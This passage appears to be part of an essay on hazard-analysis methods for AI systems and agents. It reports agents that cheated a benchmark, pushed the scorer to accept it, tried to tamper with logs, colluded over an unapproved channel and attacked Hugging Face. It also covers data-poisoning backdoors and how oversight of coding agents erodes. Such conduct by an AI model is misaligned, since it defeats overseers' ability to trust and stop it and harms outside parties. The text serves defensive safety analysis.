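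An attacker who contaminates the training data may leave the model accurate on everything except a rare pattern the attacker chose. Ordinary test recordings are unlikely to contain the pattern, so the measured error rate stays low. The attacker can also present the pattern when the safeguards are weak, whereas accidental errors are not deliberately timed. If the check on the data's origin misses the contamination, examining the model's internals is one of the few remaining ways to find it. Qi and colleagues mention tools that do this, but their stopping rule would let the team skip that step.

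Qi and colleagues suggest prioritising hazards that appear under several nodes because they may occur more often, but how often a hazard appears in the analysis partly depends on how finely the team divided the system. They connect the levels by matching guidewords, so "no action" on the vehicle may relate to "no localisation" in the software. They concede that this fails when experts choose different words for the same thing. They propose a network of probabilities as an alternative, but its numbers are only illustrative.

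No second team studied the same vehicle with an ordinary HAZOP, so the case shows that the method yields additional rows but not that the vehicle would be safer. A method that adds nodes will almost inevitably add rows. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) has the same difficulty. It extends STPA into the development and inner workings of a model, and reports that plain STPA found only some of the hazards that the extended version did. The paper calls this unsurprising, since the extended version models more control actions, and adds that the extension took more time and was more complex.

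A wider HAZOP can therefore find most of these causes if the team adds data collection and labelling as nodes. With STPA, the team also asks who would learn about a bad label and be able to correct it. Rismani and colleagues found that developers often use a data set that another group collected and processed at another time, with no channel for feedback between the two groups. A team that applies "wrong" to the labels can find that they may be bad without finding that the people who discover the errors have no way to tell the people who made them.

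### Harm that accumulates

Hong and colleagues included people only indirectly affected by their hiking assistant in their analysis, such as the organisations that manage the trails. One hazard they identified was the assistant recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. They say they would not have anticipated this without a systematic analysis.

This may hardly matter for a single walker. But suppose 50,000 people use the assistant one sunny weekend, and it sends 1 in 100 of them to the same quiet path. That puts 500 walkers on a path that can bear 200. Each person asked for a quiet path and received a reasonable answer, so a HAZOP of the replies finds no deviation.

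The remedy within HAZOP is to study a cumulative property, such as "number of walkers sent to one trail in a weekend". The guide word "more" then gives the right deviation, and the developers can set a limit. This works when somebody knows in advance which quantity accumulates and how much is too much.

Accumulation is harder to see when it affects the safeguards. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined AI agents that write code inside the companies that develop them. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents, assumed it already had monitoring, human review and sandboxes (restricted environments for running the agents), and asked what could still go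 wrong.

One of their three methods was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which is used to find problems that ordinary variation can cause even when nothing fails. The analysts list the activities in a system and record what each one needs and produces, what regulates it and when it happens. They then consider what would happen if several activities were near the limits of their normal range at once.

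In one of the resulting patterns, staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the agents produce more and more code. Each decision is sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures and all loosen control. Suppose four independent checks each catch 90 per cent of dangerous changes. One dangerous change in 10,000 gets past all of them (0.1⁴). If every check slips to 70 per cent, 81 in 10,000 get through (0.3⁴), yet a company that reviewed each check separately might consider the decline tolerable.

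Two other patterns concern how people judge the agent's work. As its code accumulates, the tests and conventions that reviewers use to recognise a bad change increasingly reflect the agent's choices, including its biases. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation together with the code, so they tend to confirm that the code does what it was meant to do instead of judging it independently. The remaining pattern appears suddenly, when the company installs a new model while its monitors are still set up for the old one.

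Carlucci and colleagues set HAZOP aside without trying it because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear intent, not "adversarial dynamics". Some of their findings would nevertheless fit an ordinary HAZOP worksheet. Using STPA, they found that an order to shut down an agent may come after the agent has produced something harmful, and that a monitor's risk score may reach the reviewers after they have approved the code. Any HAZOP team that applied the guide word "late" to those two flows would find both hazards.

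The gradual loosening is different because it has no single flow to which a team could apply a guideword. The team could still study the quantities behind it. If reviewers have 40 hours a week for 100 changes, each change gets 24 minutes. If the agents then produce 400 changes a week, each gets 6 minutes. Applying "less" to review time per change would reveal this drop. Carlucci and colleagues want companies to report such figures regularly, including the volume of agents' code relative to reviewers' capacity, the delay between an alert and a response, and the number and age of exceptions.

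Carlucci and colleagues identified possible patterns but did not observe them in practice. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, whereas the researchers had only public descriptions of how people are supposed to work. A language model helped suggest candidate patterns, and they discarded two that did not hold up. They expect that other analysts would get somewhat different results from the same sources.

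### Flows that nobody drew

Designers should have included some of the missing flows. Carlucci and colleagues looked for these with a third method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which examines a description of a planned system for gaps in its controls. They applied it to AI developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant law, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the documents identify somebody who can widen an agent's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. They also mention the power to pause deployment without naming who holds it. Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that these roles are missing in practice, since companies may not publish them.

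A HAZOP team would tend to overlook powers that nobody holds, because it applies guidewords to the lines on a drawing and these powers have no line. STECA helps here because analysts use it to work out which lines should exist.

Agents create a further problem because they can open channels themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit weaknesses in software. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 of them nevertheless used a shared channel that nobody had approved. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on the test. They then cooperated for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. They also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, for several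 days. The channel carried more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

These findings come from two staff members of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and from Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's full report (2026), published under the same title, OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigation was still short and took place on the premises of the company concerned. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Until somebody does that, the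 cause before deployment remains open.

A HAZOP diagram of the test would probably have shown a task going into each sandbox, an answer going to the scorer, and logs going to a monitor. It would have had no line between sandboxes, since sandboxes are meant to keep agents apart. A team applying guidewords to the lines would therefore have had no reason to discuss messages between agents.

A wider HAZOP could have covered communication between agents by treating each separation as a node with the intent "nothing passes". The guide word "as well as" then gives the deviation "messages pass between agents". The 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs, but one row can cover them all because the sandboxes are alike. That row would not have shown how messages could get through, but it could have led to useful requirements, such as an alarm for unexpected traffic and a plan for stopping every agent at once.

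The consequences of the deviation are also unlike any on the train-door worksheet. When the door model misses a passenger, the error does not spread to other doors or weaken the pressure strip. If each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in the safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent, and on average about one gets through. But if the agents share a channel, the first to succeed can tell the rest, and all 1,200 may get through.

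The agents' errors were also directed towards a goal. They were trying to get a high score, and they tried to mislead the scorer and alter logs that could have exposed them. This is worse than the weaknesses shared by a camera and a pressure strip, because the agent that fails also acts on its own safeguards. A HAZOP worksheet lists safeguards on the assumption that the deviation does not affect them. For an agent, the team has to ask whether it could reach each safeguard and whether disabling that safeguard would bring it closer to its goal.

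This casts doubt on the defence's reliance on safeguards outside the model. According to Axios, researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers would also have to change the agents' behaviour, which a black-box HAZOP does not examine.

An order to stop an agent may also come too late. The attack on Hugging Face went on for several days. Carlucci and colleagues did not study this incident, but in their STPA they identified slow decision-making and a missing or delayed warning as general reasons why a stop order may be late. A guideword could have prompted the same concern if the team had drawn the flow from the monitor to the person with the power to stop the agents.

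The alternatives to HAZOP also have gaps here. An STPA diagram shows only the commands and feedback the analysts know about, so it would omit an unapproved channel too. Rismani and colleagues studied three systems, none of them an agent of this kind, but they expect that mapping where people lack control would help. Carlucci and colleagues point out that FRAM assumes variation comes from people and machines doing their best, not from deliberate attempts to evade the controls.

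HILLS comes closest with "perturbed", but Qi and colleagues used that word for an attacker outside the system. For an agent, a team would need to borrow from security work and treat the component itself as a possible attacker. The team would start by listing everything the agent can read, write or call, rather than the outputs it is supposed to produce. The list would include any resource that two sandboxes share, even if nobody intended it as a way to communicate.
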